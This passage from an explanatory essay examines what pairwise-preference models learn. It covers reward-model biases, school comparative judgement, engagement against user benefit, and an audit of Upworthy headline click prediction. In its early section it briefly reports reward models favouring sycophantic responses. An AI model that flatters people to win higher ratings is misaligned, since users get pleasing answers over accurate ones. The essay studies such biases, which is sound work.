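Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Annotators had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it. So annotators chose responses with jargon more often than not in the training data, even though jargon made people less likely to choose a response in the experiment. Perhaps the training responses with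 jargon often came from more capable AI models, or answered technical questions where the terms belonged. The experiment may also have used heavier jargon than people normally see. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature becomes more noticeable when it is the main difference between two responses.

This comparison makes the training data a plausible source of the bias, but it doesn't prove that the data caused it. A direct test would be to balance the jargon in the training pairs, train a new reward model and see whether the preference goes away.

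Their correction adds new training pairs instead. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the other response as the winner. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly affected their results on a general benchmark. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance would explain.

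For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly. The text with the feature always loses in the new pairs, so a model trained on them learns to penalize the feature, even though people liked lists and were evenly divided on sycophancy. To match people, a correction would have to use their measured preferences as its target. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) avoids part of this problem by also training on pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and are labelled as ties, which teaches a model to ignore a feature instead of penalizing it.

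### What a successful intervention proves

Suppose the analyst on the gardening forum makes 1,000 counterfactual pairs, and readers choose the version with a numeral 60% of the time, while they choose a control paraphrase only 50% of the time. This is strong evidence for claim 4, that the feature changes what people choose. The evidence applies only to that change, in those texts, for those readers, and visitors to a poetry forum might not want numerals.

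An average can also hide groups who react differently. Loghmani gives the example of a message that persuades most patients to take their medication but works badly for others. To find out how far a result extends, the analyst has to test other texts and readers. *Words that work*, for instance, took ideas about wording from headline experiments and tested them on new experiments and on social media posts.

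Even with the 60% result, numerals may explain only a small part of the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that in only one forum pair in ten, one text has a numeral and the other doesn't. A rule that picks the text with the numeral in those pairs and guesses in the rest would be right 51% of the time. That is 1 percentage point better than chance, while the classifier is 20 points better.

Finally, the experiment measures what readers choose, not whether they are right to choose it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people picked the more structured response about nine times in ten, but nobody tested whether they understood it better.

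## Whether the features are the intended ones

Whether a feature is the intended one depends on what the data is for. If including numerals gets an answer more votes on the gardening forum, that is enough for an owner who wants to put popular answers at the top of each page. A plant charity that wants to learn which answers help people with sick plants would also need to know whether numerals make answers more helpful.

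To test claim 5, the analyst should therefore start by writing down what the choices should measure, before fitting the model. Someone who already knows that the classifier favours numerals can easily decide that "helpful" meant "precise" all along. For the charity, the statement might be: "An answer is helpful if following it would make the plant healthier without harming anyone. Jokes, the author's reputation and length for its own sake don't count."

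### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem when they design tests, because they can't observe qualities such as anxiety or reading ability directly. They call such a quality a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores reflect it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick argued that testers should also consider the social consequences of using the scores.

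Construct validity can fail in two ways. Scores may reflect something irrelevant, as when voters on the forum reward a joke. They may also leave out part of the construct, as when voters don't notice that a recommended pesticide is poisonous to cats. Psychologists call these problems construct-irrelevant variance and construct under-representation. Most tests have some of each, and the textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* treats validity as a matter of degree.

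Missing features are harder to detect than irrelevant ones. An analyst who lists the features a classifier uses to predict votes may spot an irrelevant one, such as jokes. But if voters ignore whether a pesticide is safe, safety won't appear on the list. To find that gap, the analyst has to check whether each part of the written statement of intended features influences the choices.

### Comparative judgement in schools

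Some teachers and exam boards grade work by comparative judgement. Judges look at two pieces at a time and choose the better one, usually without a detailed mark scheme. A Bradley-Terry or similar model then turns their choices into a score for each piece. Researchers have tested how consistent these scores are and what they measure.

The usual measure of consistency, scale separation reliability, estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in how good the work seems to the judges, from 0 to 1. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners.

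That figure is probably too high, because the software chose the pairs adaptively, matching essays that had done about equally well so far. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the choices are random. A likely reason is that an average essay can keep a high score after winning its first few comparisons by luck. Random pairing would soon match it with weaker-looking essays, and losing to some of them would lower its score. Adaptive pairing matches it mainly with other early winners. It then wins about half the time, as the model predicts for a good essay facing other good essays, so its score stays high.

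Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but this fell to 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A separate study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, but its scores correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. The scale with the lower reliability was therefore at least as valid by this test.

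Analysts can avoid the inflation by pairing essays at random and collecting enough comparisons. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that 10 comparisons per item are generally enough, while *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41. But even a correct reliability figure shows only that the judges' choices are consistent, which they would also be if every judge simply preferred neat handwriting.

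### What the judges respond to

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, tested whether judges respond to features they should ignore. They used answers to short and medium-length written questions from a physical education exam for 16-year-olds. The mark scheme gave no credit for spelling or grammar, so these were irrelevant by definition. In an English exam, they could be part of what the exam is meant to measure.

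Chambers and Cunningham made two versions of each of 40 exam scripts, differing in one of four features, with ten scripts per feature. For three of the features, a volunteer copied out both versions so that the handwriting was the same. Ten experienced examiners, who didn't know about the changes, ranked the scripts in groups of four, and each examiner saw only one version of any script. The table converts the resulting scores to approximate marks out of 60. The 95% intervals were calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

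| Change to the script | Average effect in marks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers replaced with blanks | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 |
| Handwriting made easier to read | +4.7 | −0.1 to +9.4 |
| Spelling, punctuation and grammar corrected | +1.3 | −2.3 to +4.8 |
| Crossings-out and insertions tidied up | +1.0 | −6.4 to +8.3 |

A blank and a wrong answer both earn zero marks, but the examiners ranked scripts with blanks lower. An earlier experiment with chemistry scripts had suggested the same effect, of about two marks. The handwriting result is borderline, and some of the originals were so hard to read that examiners may not have known whether an answer was correct. Tidiness had no detectable effect, which Chambers and Cunningham found encouraging, but with only ten scripts, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of five marks.

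The scores in this experiment had a reliability of 0.8, and those for a random sample of unaltered scripts from the previous year correlated at 0.92 with the original marks. No one would have suspected from either figure that blanks mattered.

Researchers can also ask judges for their reasons. Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues (2018), in *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, had 27 Flemish teachers compare texts by 135 secondary-school students and explain each choice. Of the 596 explanations, 61% mentioned how the text was organised and 59% mentioned its argument. Only 1% were solely about mechanical matters such as spelling, references or layout. This is decent evidence that the teachers considered several aspects of quality. But only 5% of the explanations mentioned whether the text suited its audience, which the official writing goals included. The teachers may have neglected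 this goal, or they may have included it under style.

Explanations are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people may not know what influenced them or may not want to admit it. The teachers had also heard a description of the official goals before they started. They mentioned length in only 33 of the 2,054 points they made, but a teacher who liked a longer text because it seemed more thorough would probably have cited its argument instead.

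*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) disputes the argument, sometimes made by advocates of comparative judgement, that its scores are valid because they combine experts' views. Combining many judges' views cancels out their individual quirks but preserves any bias they share, such as the examiners' apparent bias against blanks. Excluding judges who often disagree with the others raises reliability, but it can make the shared bias worse, since those judges may have noticed something the others missed.

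### When people do more than they want to

School judges at least try to choose the better work, but people who click or keep scrolling may not be judging anything, and they may later wish they had stopped. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host may refill the empty bowl, although the guest was hoping the chips would go away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been right.

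Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item in a feed, there is a probability p that the impulsive part wants another, in which case the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective part decides. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. On average,

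session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants, and the second the extra ones the user views on impulse. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective part doesn't open the site.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Feed | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
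| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.83, p = 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the average session from 5 items to 6, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A site that measures only session length can't distinguish between them, even with a perfectly randomised experiment. Similarly, a classifier could correctly predict every time which of two feeds will hold people longer without showing which feed they would be glad to have seen.

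Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the site wants to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. In their model, if more tempting items are also more valuable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising while benefit falls. The model doesn't show how often real sites pass that point. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective part's preferences are the user's real ones, which can't be proved from the model.

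### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues measured this kind of conflict directly in their Twitter study, which compared the algorithm's selections with recent tweets from the accounts people followed. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets of each kind for every participant, using a browser extension that hid the algorithm's selection while collecting it. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

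Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so the political tweets that kept people there were not the ones they said they wanted.

Participants' other answers suggest why. The political tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the recent ones. Its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards people's political opponents, and participants felt worse about those opponents after reading it.

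Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by their stated preferences. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So stated preferences can also be a poor measure if the aim is, say, a well-informed public. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

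The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and about half of the tweets available for reordering came from the engagement algorithm. A site with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI responses

Ratings of AI responses are more deliberate than clicks, but they too can depend on features that nobody asked about. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, length had the strongest association with people's ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for other features and for which model wrote the response. The figure for relevance to the prompt was 3.7 points. Cautionary language made almost no difference, although people had rated the importance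 of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

People's stated priorities did match the ratings when Chen and colleagues measured safety by other participants' impressions instead of by cautionary phrases, which are a poor measure of it, so the earlier result doesn't make those priorities meaningless. Testing whether choices reflect an intended feature therefore requires a good measure of that feature, and counting words often isn't one.

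People also perceived longer responses as more factual. These responses may have been more factual, since they had room for more facts, or their length may just have made them look well researched. The data don't show which is true, because nobody independently checked the facts.

Asking people why they chose a response didn't reveal the role of length either. Their reasons closely followed how well they thought the response did on the attribute in question (standardised coefficient 0.55), but not its length (0.03). The Flemish teachers' explanations may have the same limitation. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" may report their impression accurately without knowing what in the text created it.

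None of this showed up in pair accuracy. A model that did not account for individual differences ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, and adding people's stated priorities in four different ways did not detectably improve this. A more flexible model, also without individual differences, gained 1.1 percentage points. Someone trying only to raise accuracy would have had no reason to ask people about their priorities.

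### The case for trusting behaviour

Behaviour is sometimes better evidence of what people want than their own reports. Someone may tell a survey that they want more foreign news because it sounds respectable, then read about football every day. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people's accounts of what influenced their judgments are only partly accurate, and that people will even explain choices they never made. Readers give up a little time when they click but nothing when they answer a survey, so clicks may reflect their preferences more accurately.

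Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this view when the impulsive part plays no role (p = 0), because people then stay longer when they want more of the content. So whether to trust behaviour or reports depends partly on how impulsive the behaviour is. Buying a book after reading a sample is better evidence of a considered preference than letting the next video start automatically.

An editor who only wants clicks can treat any feature that reliably changes clicks as intended, whether it is a vivid verb or the question mark that is more common in losing headlines. This editor isn't using clicks to measure some other quality. Calling the features unintended because readers might regret clicking would replace the editor's purpose with someone else's. But the editor can't also describe the classifier as a measure of good journalism, just as a developer can't assume that user ratings measure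 how accurate an AI system's answers are.

Even people who want engagement usually want it to last. In the example above, making the feed more tempting lengthens sessions until the user quits altogether. If a site's operators care about next year's visits, they should check how well this week's session length predicts those visits.

### Checking against other judgments and outcomes

The charity could start by asking experts to judge the pairs that the classifier has already predicted. Suppose three experienced gardeners look at 300 held-out pairs without names or vote counts and choose the answer that better fits the written statement. Their majority choice agrees with the votes on 195 pairs (65%). Two classifiers, C and D, could then have these results:

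| | Correct where votes and experts agree (195 pairs) | Sides with the votes where they disagree (105 pairs) | Agreement with votes | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 126 | 84 | 70% | 49% |
| Model D | 157 | 53 | 70% | 70% |

Both models have a pair accuracy of 70% on the votes. Model C is no better than a coin toss at predicting the experts' choices, and its predictions usually match the votes when the votes and the experts differ. Most of what it has learned must be specific to the votes. Model D predicts the experts' choices as well as it predicts the votes, so it would be much more useful to the charity, although the charity couldn't distinguish it from model C using the votes alone.

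The experts' judgments need checking too. If the experts often disagree with one another, even an excellent model will match them only moderately well. They may also share an irrelevant preference with the voters, such as a preference for longer answers. Testing on pairs of similar length, or on pairs that differ only in length, would help to detect such a preference.

When the construct is what readers want, experts may be the wrong people to ask. The analyst can instead ask readers for a more reflective judgment of the same texts, as Milli and colleagues did, or ask them a week later whether they were glad to have read the texts. By then, they can take into account whether the advice worked.

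Sometimes it also helps to ask people who shouldn't be able to judge the construct. Chambers and Cunningham describe a study in which mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared written explanations of mathematical proof. The two groups' scores correlated only modestly, and the non-mathematicians didn't produce a reliable scale. This suggests that the mathematicians' choices depended on mathematical knowledge and not just on good writing. If people who had never owned a plant ranked the forum's answers just as the expert gardeners did, the charity would have reason to ask whether the experts had used their expertise.

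Another approach is to test the classifier on a second audience or a different outcome. Vitello and Bramley ran this kind of test when they compared scores with marks for a different essay, because a score that reflects writing ability should predict how well the same student writes on another occasion. The charity could test whether a classifier trained on upvotes predicts which answers visitors to another gardening site prefer, or which answers people later say solved their problem.

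A classifier that has learned the intended features may still fail to transfer, for example because the climates differ or the second audience has more experience. Successful transfer doesn't show that it has learned them either, since a classifier that has learned only length will transfer well if both audiences like long answers. The charity would learn more from an outcome that length can affect only by making the advice better, such as whether the tomato plant is still alive a month later.

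## A full audit of headline click predictions

Upworthy, a website famous for headlines that people found hard to resist, tested its headlines on randomly assigned readers. The results are public, and analysts can run nearly all the checks described so far on this one dataset.

### How the tests worked

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. For each article, editors wrote several previews, each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short text. When a browser requested a page, the site's software placed one randomly chosen preview on it, often in the sidebar. Editors watched the running totals and ended the test when they thought they had seen enough.

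Random assignment rules out topic, author, timing and exposure as explanations for a headline's win. It doesn't rule out the image, since some previews differed in both image and headline. The archive doesn't include the images, but it has a code for each one, so analysts can compare only headlines that appeared with the same image.

The audience still varied from test to test. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that a popular article about a celebrity could fill the site with that celebrity's fans for a day. A comparison within that day's test would be fair, but its result might not hold for other readers.

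Without random assignment, a similar accuracy is much weaker evidence about the effect of wording. In *Preference-based learning for news headline recommendation*, Bouras, Durand and Khoury (2025) trained a model on Facebook posts by the French Canadian newspaper Le Soleil. The model ordered 84 to 85% of headline pairs correctly. But the two headlines in a pair belonged to different articles posted at different times, and one might have had under 100 clicks and the other more than 10,000. That accuracy is good enough for choosing which article to promote, but it can't show that wording caused the difference in clicks.

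### The fault in the random assignment

In 2023, a researcher noticed that some Upworthy tests had shown their versions to unequal numbers of visitors, with differences too large to be chance. Matias (2024) reports that when the archive's creators looked for the cause, the code that assigned headlines seemed to work properly. Their best guess is that the problem was in a cache, an outside service that stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. It apparently stored a page with one headline and showed that copy to everyone until it expired, then did the same with another headline.

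The site would then have shown the headlines in turn instead of assigning them to visitors at random. If a celebrity's fans arrived while one headline was showing, that headline would have had a different audience from the others.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report in *Author Correction* that the problem occurred between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. It may have affected 7,004 tests, 22% of the archive, and they advise researchers to exclude these from causal studies. Matias asked seven research teams to repeat their published analyses without the suspect tests, and no finding changed materially. This is only mildly reassuring, because a few thousand faulty tests would rarely overturn an average over more than 20,000 sound ones.

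### Which pairs the main study used

Jung and An left out the faulty months and compared only headlines that shared an image and an opening paragraph. They took one pair of headlines from each test. They trained models on 4,928 pairs from tests created before October 2014 and evaluated them on 2,892 held-out pairs from later tests.

They chose the two headlines with the smallest p-value for the difference in click rates, provided it was below 0.05. In the headline tests analysed in *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024), an average headline had about 3,600 views and 48 clicks, so one headline would need roughly 50% more clicks than the other for the difference to be significant.

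Only 67% of the experiments in the test period had such a pair, so the accuracy on these pairs doesn't apply to the other third. An editor can't know in advance whether a new article's experiment will have one.

Some of the labels must be wrong too. If four headlines were equally good, luck alone would make at least one of their six pairs significant about 20% of the time. Because 67% of experiments had a significant pair, at most about 12% of the chosen pairs could be significant by luck alone, and half of those would still have the right label. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore probably above 90%. This estimate is rough because editors could stop a test when they liked the result, which makes lucky winners more common.

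### Asking a model and training it on clicks

Jung and An compared models they only prompted for a prediction with models they trained on the clicks. Qwen3-8B is an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B is a much smaller version.

| Method | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once which got more clicks | 72.1% |
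| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click shares | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% |

All of these results are above chance. With 2,892 pairs, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so even 53.7% is four standard errors above 50%. Jung and An decided in advance that their main comparison would be between the last two rows. The difference between those rows is small enough to be luck.

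To train the model on click shares, they gave it up to eight headlines from one test, labelled A, B, C and so on, and asked which one readers had clicked the most. They then adjusted the model until its probabilities for the letters matched the headlines' relative click rates. If headline A had a click rate of 2% and B and C had 1% each, the target was 50% for A and 25% each for B and C.

The jump from 53.7% to 86.5% makes asking a model to pick the winner look less accurate than it can be. The model asked was a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to answer questions. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to follow instructions got about 56%, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 72.1%. Opus did only slightly better, at 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, when it reasoned for longer and took the majority of five votes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 62.8% to 71.2%, about the same level as Opus, when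 it saw the ten most similar training pairs with their winners marked.

The prompted Qwen model's internal representations of the headlines contained useful information that its answers didn't reflect. Jung and An fitted a logistic regression to these representations, without changing the model, and it reached 81.3% accuracy.

In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a click rate of 1.20%, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had 0.27%. Qwen and Opus both chose the Batman headline when asked, and the trained model chose the other. Jung and An picked this example because Qwen and Opus got it wrong, so it isn't typical.

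### Finding the best headline in a whole test

An editor usually wants the best of several headlines. The model that scored 86.5% on pairs picked the headline with the highest click rate in only 46.1% of full tests, which had 4.28 headlines on average. Random guessing would be right 25.1% of the time.

These figures are compatible. The pairs contrast headlines with very different click rates, often the best and the worst, but finding the best headline also requires telling it apart from close rivals. The 46.1% also covers experiments without a clearly separated pair, and in many of those, luck may have decided which headline had the highest click rate.

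Ye and colleagues got similar results with 17,681 tests. A fine-tuned Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 46.9% of the time, and a linear regression on embeddings 46.3% of the time. But they report a chance level of 33.0%, so their models gained less over guessing than Jung and An's did. Their test set was also unusually easy. When they repeated the embedding method with five other random splits, its accuracy was 40 to 41%.

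They concluded that such models can't replace experiments, but can make them more efficient. Their method, LOLA, treats a prediction as if it came from earlier views. A predicted click rate of 1%, for example, might count as 10 clicks from 1,000 imaginary views. The site then shows the promising headlines more often and corrects the predictions as real clicks come in. In simulations with little traffic, LOLA and the model's predictions alone each got 8 to 9% more clicks than running an ordinary test and then publishing the winner. With more traffic, LOLA beat the predictions alone by 4 to 5%.

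A model that fails to pick the winning headline more than half the time can still be worth using. Its choice may be the second-best headline, and it can choose without testing any headlines on readers.

### What people and simulated readers choose

Ye and colleagues also asked university students to choose the more attractive headline in pairs with significantly different click rates. The students chose the headline with the higher click rate 45.2% of the time in one survey and 51.6% in another. Ye and colleagues conclude that neither figure differs significantly from guessing.

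The first figure, 45.2%, is odd because it would be about four standard errors below chance even if only half of that survey's 3,809 responses counted. Perhaps the students preferred the losing headlines, or perhaps some answers of "equally good" counted as errors, although Ye and colleagues report excluding them. In any case, students in 2024 were saying what they found attractive, while the clicks came from Upworthy's visitors about ten years earlier, so the surveys don't show how well those visitors could have predicted their own clicks.

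Some companies try to predict how an audience will respond by asking a language model to play its members. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) tested this method on 190 Upworthy experiments in which one headline clearly beat all the others. Two models rated each headline 30 times as a generic reader and 30 times as a panel of ten invented people with different demographic traits.

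| Model | Panel of ten found the winner | Generic reader found the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

The invented people made the predictions worse. Maiorano kept only tests with a clear winner, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 46.1% above. Forty-two of the 190 tests came from the faulty months. Without them, the generic reader was still ahead by 11 points for Gemini and 22 for GPT-4.1, but its advantage in ranking all the headlines was no longer clear for Gemini.

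Jung and An found that a mixture of eight personas scored 71.0% on their 600-pair subset, about the same as Opus without personas. It isn't clear why personas fail to help. Maiorano suggests that playing a role may add irrelevant details, but didn't test this. In a less controlled comparison on Reddit titles, however, the panel picked the winner more often than the generic reader did.

### Leaks, memory and changing tastes

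Editors sometimes retested the same headlines, so a random split could put copies of one headline in both the training and test data. Ye and colleagues removed such duplicates. Jung and An split the data by date, so this risk remains mainly around October 2014, when a follow-up to a September test could fall in the test period. If such duplicates had inflated accuracy much, it should have been highest in October. But the small Qwen model, for which Jung and An report monthly accuracy, got 82.4% in October and between 80.5% and 87.2% in the later months.

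Readers' tastes could also have changed, especially after Facebook began to demote click-bait in August 2014. Jung and An tested this by training the embedding classifier on 882 pairs from before 25 June 2013 and testing it on pairs from 2015. Its accuracy was 3.3 points lower than with full training. Training on the same number of recent pairs lowered it by 1.9 points, so most of the loss came from having less data. The remaining 1.4 points could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues found almost no difference between splitting by date (46.25%) and splitting at random (46.28%). Two years may be too short to reveal much change, and neither result shows that these models would predict clicks today.

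Memorisation is a more serious worry with a public archive. Upworthy published only the headlines that its editors chose after testing, so a language model trained on text from the site could recognise many winners without using any information about readers. Jung and An gave Qwen3-8B the first half of each of 600 test headlines and had it complete them. It completed only one exactly, and it reproduced winners no better than losers.

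This check would miss a vague familiarity with the winners. But any such familiarity helped the model little before training, when it picked the winner only 53.7% of the time. Jung and An didn't check the Claude models, whose instructions named Upworthy and the years of the tests. Memory could only have helped those models, so it can't explain why they did worse than the trained ones.

### Which features won clicks

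Jung and An measured how seven features related to the actual winners and to each model's choices. In the table, a positive number means the headline with the feature, or with more words, tended to win or be chosen.

| Feature | Actual clicks | Qwen3-8B, asked | Claude Opus 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B, trained on click shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | −0.174 | +0.075 | −0.072 | −0.176 |
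| Length in words | +0.118 | +0.151 | +0.171 | +0.160 |
| Digit | +0.111 | +0.070 | +0.121 | +0.124 |
| "I", "me" or "my" | +0.109 | +0.048 | +0.064 | +0.117 |
| Negation | +0.035 | −0.054 | +0.002 | +0.057 |
| Emphasis | −0.030 | +0.046 | −0.024 | −0.047 |
| "You" or "your" | −0.010 | +0.018 | −0.010 | −0.029 |

In the actual clicks, the last three correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. Question marks had the strongest effect, and the Qwen model that was asked to choose got its direction wrong. Random mistakes would have weakened the correlation but not reversed it, so the model must have systematically favored headlines with question marks. It still favored them when Jung and An asked which headline had received more clicks instead of which one it would click.

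The result for Opus is less clear. A predictor with 72% accuracy and errors unrelated to question marks would have a correlation of about −0.077, almost the same as Opus's −0.072. Jung and An's main test compares Opus with the embedding classifier after adding enough errors to the classifier's predictions to match Opus's accuracy. By that standard, Opus penalises question marks too little.

The trained model's predictions correlate more strongly with headline length than the clicks do, but this isn't necessarily a mistake. If longer headlines have a slight advantage, a good model will pick them fairly consistently, even though they will often get fewer clicks by chance.

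None of these features comes close to explaining the model's 86.5% accuracy. At least one headline had a question mark in 725 of the 2,892 pairs. The correlation implies that when only one headline had one, that headline lost at least two thirds of the time. Someone who always picked against the question mark in those pairs and guessed on all the others would be right at most 54% of the time overall. If the four features with clear effects were unrelated to one another, combining them would give about 60% accuracy, which accounts for only 10 of the model's 36.5 points above chance.

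Jung and An fit a regression to all seven features, which would test this directly, but they report its accuracy only in an appendix that they plan to release with their code. The regression on word counts was 69.4% accurate, so individual words and two-word phrases can account for about half of the trained model's advantage over guessing. But thousands of small word weights are hard to turn into writing advice.

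They also removed one type of headline at a time from the training data and tested the models on pairs that contained it. Removing headlines with question marks lowered the embedding classifier's accuracy on those pairs only slightly, from 77.9% to 77.4%. Removing first-person headlines made no measurable difference to its accuracy, while removing headlines with digits lowered it by 2.1 points. A fine-tuned language model's accuracy didn't clearly drop for any type. These models could therefore predict that headlines with question marks would lose without having seen any in training. They probably relied on other wording that often appears with question marks, such as the vague "What gives?" in the Batman headline. Jung and An didn't repeat this test with the model that scored 86.5%.

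### Whether the features caused the clicks

Jung and An caution that these correlations don't explain why readers clicked. Editors wrote the headlines to win clicks, not to isolate a feature, so headlines with question marks may differ from the alternatives in many other ways. For example, editors may have asked a question when they had nothing surprising to say.

Jung and An cite Peters, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), who tried to separate the features statistically and found that numerals in Upworthy headlines raised click-through by 5.2% after controls. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a click rate of 1.00% to about 1.05%. With 3,500 views per headline, chance alone shifts the difference in click rate between two headlines by about 0.24 percentage points. A single test would therefore have almost no chance of detecting the effect, and numerals could decide very few pairs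 even if they reliably attract a few more readers.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs and found that headlines got more clicks when they were longer or used negative emotion words or singular first-person pronouns such as "I", but fewer when they used "we". *Negativity drives online news consumption* also found that negative words increased clicks, across 22,743 tests. Its researchers chose their hypotheses using one part of the archive and tested them on another, so the result is unlikely to be a chance pattern. Both teams got nearly the same results after removing the faulty months.

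*Reading dies in complexity* found that simpler headlines did better at both Upworthy and The Washington Post, so the preference for them isn't limited to Upworthy's visitors.

These results make it likely that some features affect clicks. The remaining doubt is whether the controls captured everything correlated with those features. Testing counterfactual pairs on readers would help resolve that doubt.

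### News clicks and watch time

Training on behaviour didn't give the same large advantage on records from Microsoft News, which Jung and An also used. The task was to pick, from a short list, the one article that a reader had clicked. Guessing would be right 21.8% of the time. Without information about the reader, the trained Qwen model got 31.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 28.7%. Adding headlines that the reader had clicked before raised these figures to 40.2% and 38.1%. On 3,000 new lists, the trained model lost its small lead, with 38.1% against Claude's 38.6%.

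The headlines in these lists belonged to different articles, and each prediction concerned one person. Knowing that someone follows football may therefore help more in predicting a click than knowing which wording usually works. Microsoft's recommender had also chosen the articles, so the clicks partly reflect its choices.

Watch time was even harder to predict. Given the captions of two KuaiRand videos, the trained model picked the one the person watched for longer 56.2% of the time. Adding the viewer's history raised Sonnet's accuracy on a subset of the pairs from 53.5% to 59.4%, but hardly helped the trained model, which may not have learned to use it. People decide whether to keep watching after the video starts, and a caption may reveal little about what they see.

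On a third dataset, the trained model identified which videos had many likes per view with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for Sonnet. But a model that used only length got 68.6%. On videos matched for length, the trained model beat the length-only model by 15 points, so it had also learned something besides length.

### What the clicks were supposed to measure

Upworthy said its mission was to bring large audiences to "stuff that matters". The archive records whether people clicked, but not whether they read the article, learned anything or were glad they came. Jung and An didn't ask readers either, and they describe their models as predicting clicks, not benefit or quality.

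This is enough for an editor who only wants clicks, but others had different aims. As rivals copied Upworthy's style, its co-founder Peter Koechley apologised in 2015 for having "kind of" broken the internet, and Facebook later made such headlines less visible.

| Claim | Verdict for the Upworthy headlines | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The labels depend on the texts | Established | Models predict later tests far better than chance |
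| 2. Wording makes the difference | Established | Random assignment, with the same article and image and without the faulty months |
| 3. Features a person could name carry the accuracy | Partly supported | Four simple features predict clicks, but they seem to explain less than a third of the gain over guessing |
| 4. Changing those features changes what people choose | Partly supported | Studies with statistical controls find effects, but the headlines usually differ in several ways at once |
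| 5. The features are the intended ones | Untested, unless clicks are the goal | The archive has no measure of whether readers benefited |

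## How reward models use the same number

Pair accuracy is a weaker guide for a reward model than for a headline classifier. An editor who uses a headline classifier still writes the headlines, but a developer uses a reward model's scores to shape the writing itself, either by showing users the highest-scoring of several AI responses or by training the AI system to write responses that score highly.

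### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, a developer has a language model write two or more responses to the same prompt, such as "Why are my tomato plant's leaves yellow?" A person or another AI model then chooses the better response. The developer trains the reward model on thousands of these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number instead of the next word.

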